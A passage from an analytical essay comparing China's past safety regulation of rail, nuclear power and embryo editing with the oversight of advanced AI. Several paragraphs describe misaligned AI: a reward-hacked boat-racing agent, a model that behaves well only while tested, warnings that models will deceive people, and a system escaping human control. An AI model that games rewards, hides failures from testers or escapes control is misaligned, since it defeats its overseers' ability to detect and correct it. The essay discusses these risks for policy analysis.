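| Since early 2025 | High again after DeepSeek | Weak, with venture capital for AI start-ups down by nearly half | Mixed |

The two explanations are compatible, and both suggest that China's precautions would be unsteady. A dangerous system would be most likely to get past officials when regulation is loose, because they then have the least reason to look for problems. The crackdown that followed could be very harsh. Between 2020 and 2022 the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and destroyed most of the private tutoring industry, which shows that it will accept large losses when it considers something important enough.

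These theories explain when new rules appear better than how long old ones last. The ban on editing embryos for reproduction and the stricter reactor standards survived every period in the table. Four periods in under a decade are also so few that one could fit an explanation to them afterwards. Singer and Sheehan's theory already has difficulty explaining the latest period, because confidence and the economy now push policy in opposite directions. In 2026 the government issued ethics measures and companion rules while urging the whole economy to adopt AI, which looks like tightening and loosening at once.

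### Misaligned AI and the older dangers

Drexel and Kelley set aside the most extreme fears about AI and concentrate on accidents such as a lethal pathogen or a hacked power grid. Misalignment is harder to compare with the older cases. Ding's example is an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game. Because of that reward, the system learned to crash into the same buoys repeatedly instead of finishing the race, which nobody had intended.

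| | High-speed rail | Nuclear power | Embryo editing | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would people notice a failure? | At once | A meltdown, yes | Perhaps never | Perhaps not, if the system hides it |
| Could society survive the first one? | Yes | Yes, at great cost | Yes | Probably, unless the system is very capable |
| Could the authorities withdraw the product? | Yes | They can shut reactors down | No | Only copies they can find and control |
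| Were there foreign standards to borrow? | Yes | Yes | Mainly ethical ones | Some tests and promises, but no proven method |
| Would a halt help a foreign rival? | Hardly | Hardly | A little | Both governments fear so |

The failure in the boat race was easy to see because people watched the boat going round in circles. A more capable system might notice that its developers were testing it and behave well until they stopped. Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, has warned that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In this respect, misalignment is most like the case of the gene-edited babies, where officials depended on the offender to tell them what he had done.

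The party-state could spend five months investigating the Wenzhou crash because the danger had ended when the trains stopped. An AI system that had escaped human control might still be acting while investigators worked. There may well be many smaller failures first, and a state that took them seriously could learn from them before a serious accident. But a developer who adjusts a model until the known symptom disappears may leave the underlying problem in place and make it harder to detect.

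Whether officials can recall an AI model depends on where the copies are. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, and Chinese officials could order it to. They couldn't recall a model that people in fifty countries have downloaded, because an order from the CAC would reach only some of the copies. This limits China in particular, because many of its best models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, are published for anyone to run.

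The railways adopted European safety standards after Wenzhou, and the nuclear industry could draw on decades of foreign experience. China can borrow foreign tests for AI too, but these mostly check for specific dangerous abilities or behaviours. No foreign regulator has a tested method for proving that a very capable system will stay under control. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. China would therefore have to help develop the standard, which is much harder than adopting an existing one.

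### The race with the United States

Stopping reactor approvals in 2011 cost state companies money, but no rival country gained much from it. The Chinese government is far more worried about falling behind in AI. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had become a higher priority in Beijing but was still linked to geopolitical competition.

That description still fits. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns for international limits on AI, collected this and similar statements, and it chose encouraging ones because they support its campaign. Even so, a public warning from Xi carries more weight in China than almost any expert's opinion, and lower officials can cite it when they want stricter rules.

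Then in September Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown. He also wanted to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible and to continue restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to *Κίνα: Γιατί αρνείται να πατήσει «φρένο» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), in which the Greek news site Enikos relayed a Guardian report. A telecoms expert in Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* called the slowdown a way of stopping competitors from catching up.

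In the same week, though, China published the third version of its AI safety framework, which adds coverage of autonomous agents, hacking by powerful models and systems that might improve themselves. Enikos quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia who sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) likewise finds that Chinese technology and policy experts are sceptical of a slowdown but do not reject it outright.

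Some advisers are blunter. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026. He wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding research back. That approach would allow quite strict safety tests, but probably not a halt like the one after Fukushima.

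American politicians reason in much the same way. The Speaker of the House has said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that talk of a race is distorting the debate in both countries. Competition is therefore a strong reason to expect less restraint on AI than on reactors, but it applies to both governments.

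### What the state could do that companies can't

Some of these differences make government oversight more valuable for AI than it was for trains. Passengers can avoid an airline that crashes, but customers can't punish a company for a danger they don't know about, so somebody needs the legal right to inspect the company. Approval before training or release is also worth more if the first failure could be irreversible. Officials canZ find a leading AI project more easily than they could find He Jiankui's work, because training a leading model takes a data centre with huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which is much harder to hide than a small laboratory.

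Other differences make oversight less useful for AI. The NNSA could rely on a mature science of reactor failures, but misalignment has no equivalent, so an inspector at a data centre may not know what to look for. A company can also have a new model ready for release before officials have learned how to test the last one. Finally, Chinese rail regulators had to worry only about trains in China, whereas even a perfect Chinese AI regulator could do nothing about an American system that got out of control.

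The authorities can already intervene extensively in an AI company's affairs when they want to. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly vet investors before they can meet its managers, and have told recruiters to stop approaching its staff. So far they have used this power to protect the company's secrets and keep its engineers, but they could also use it to demand the results of its safety tests.
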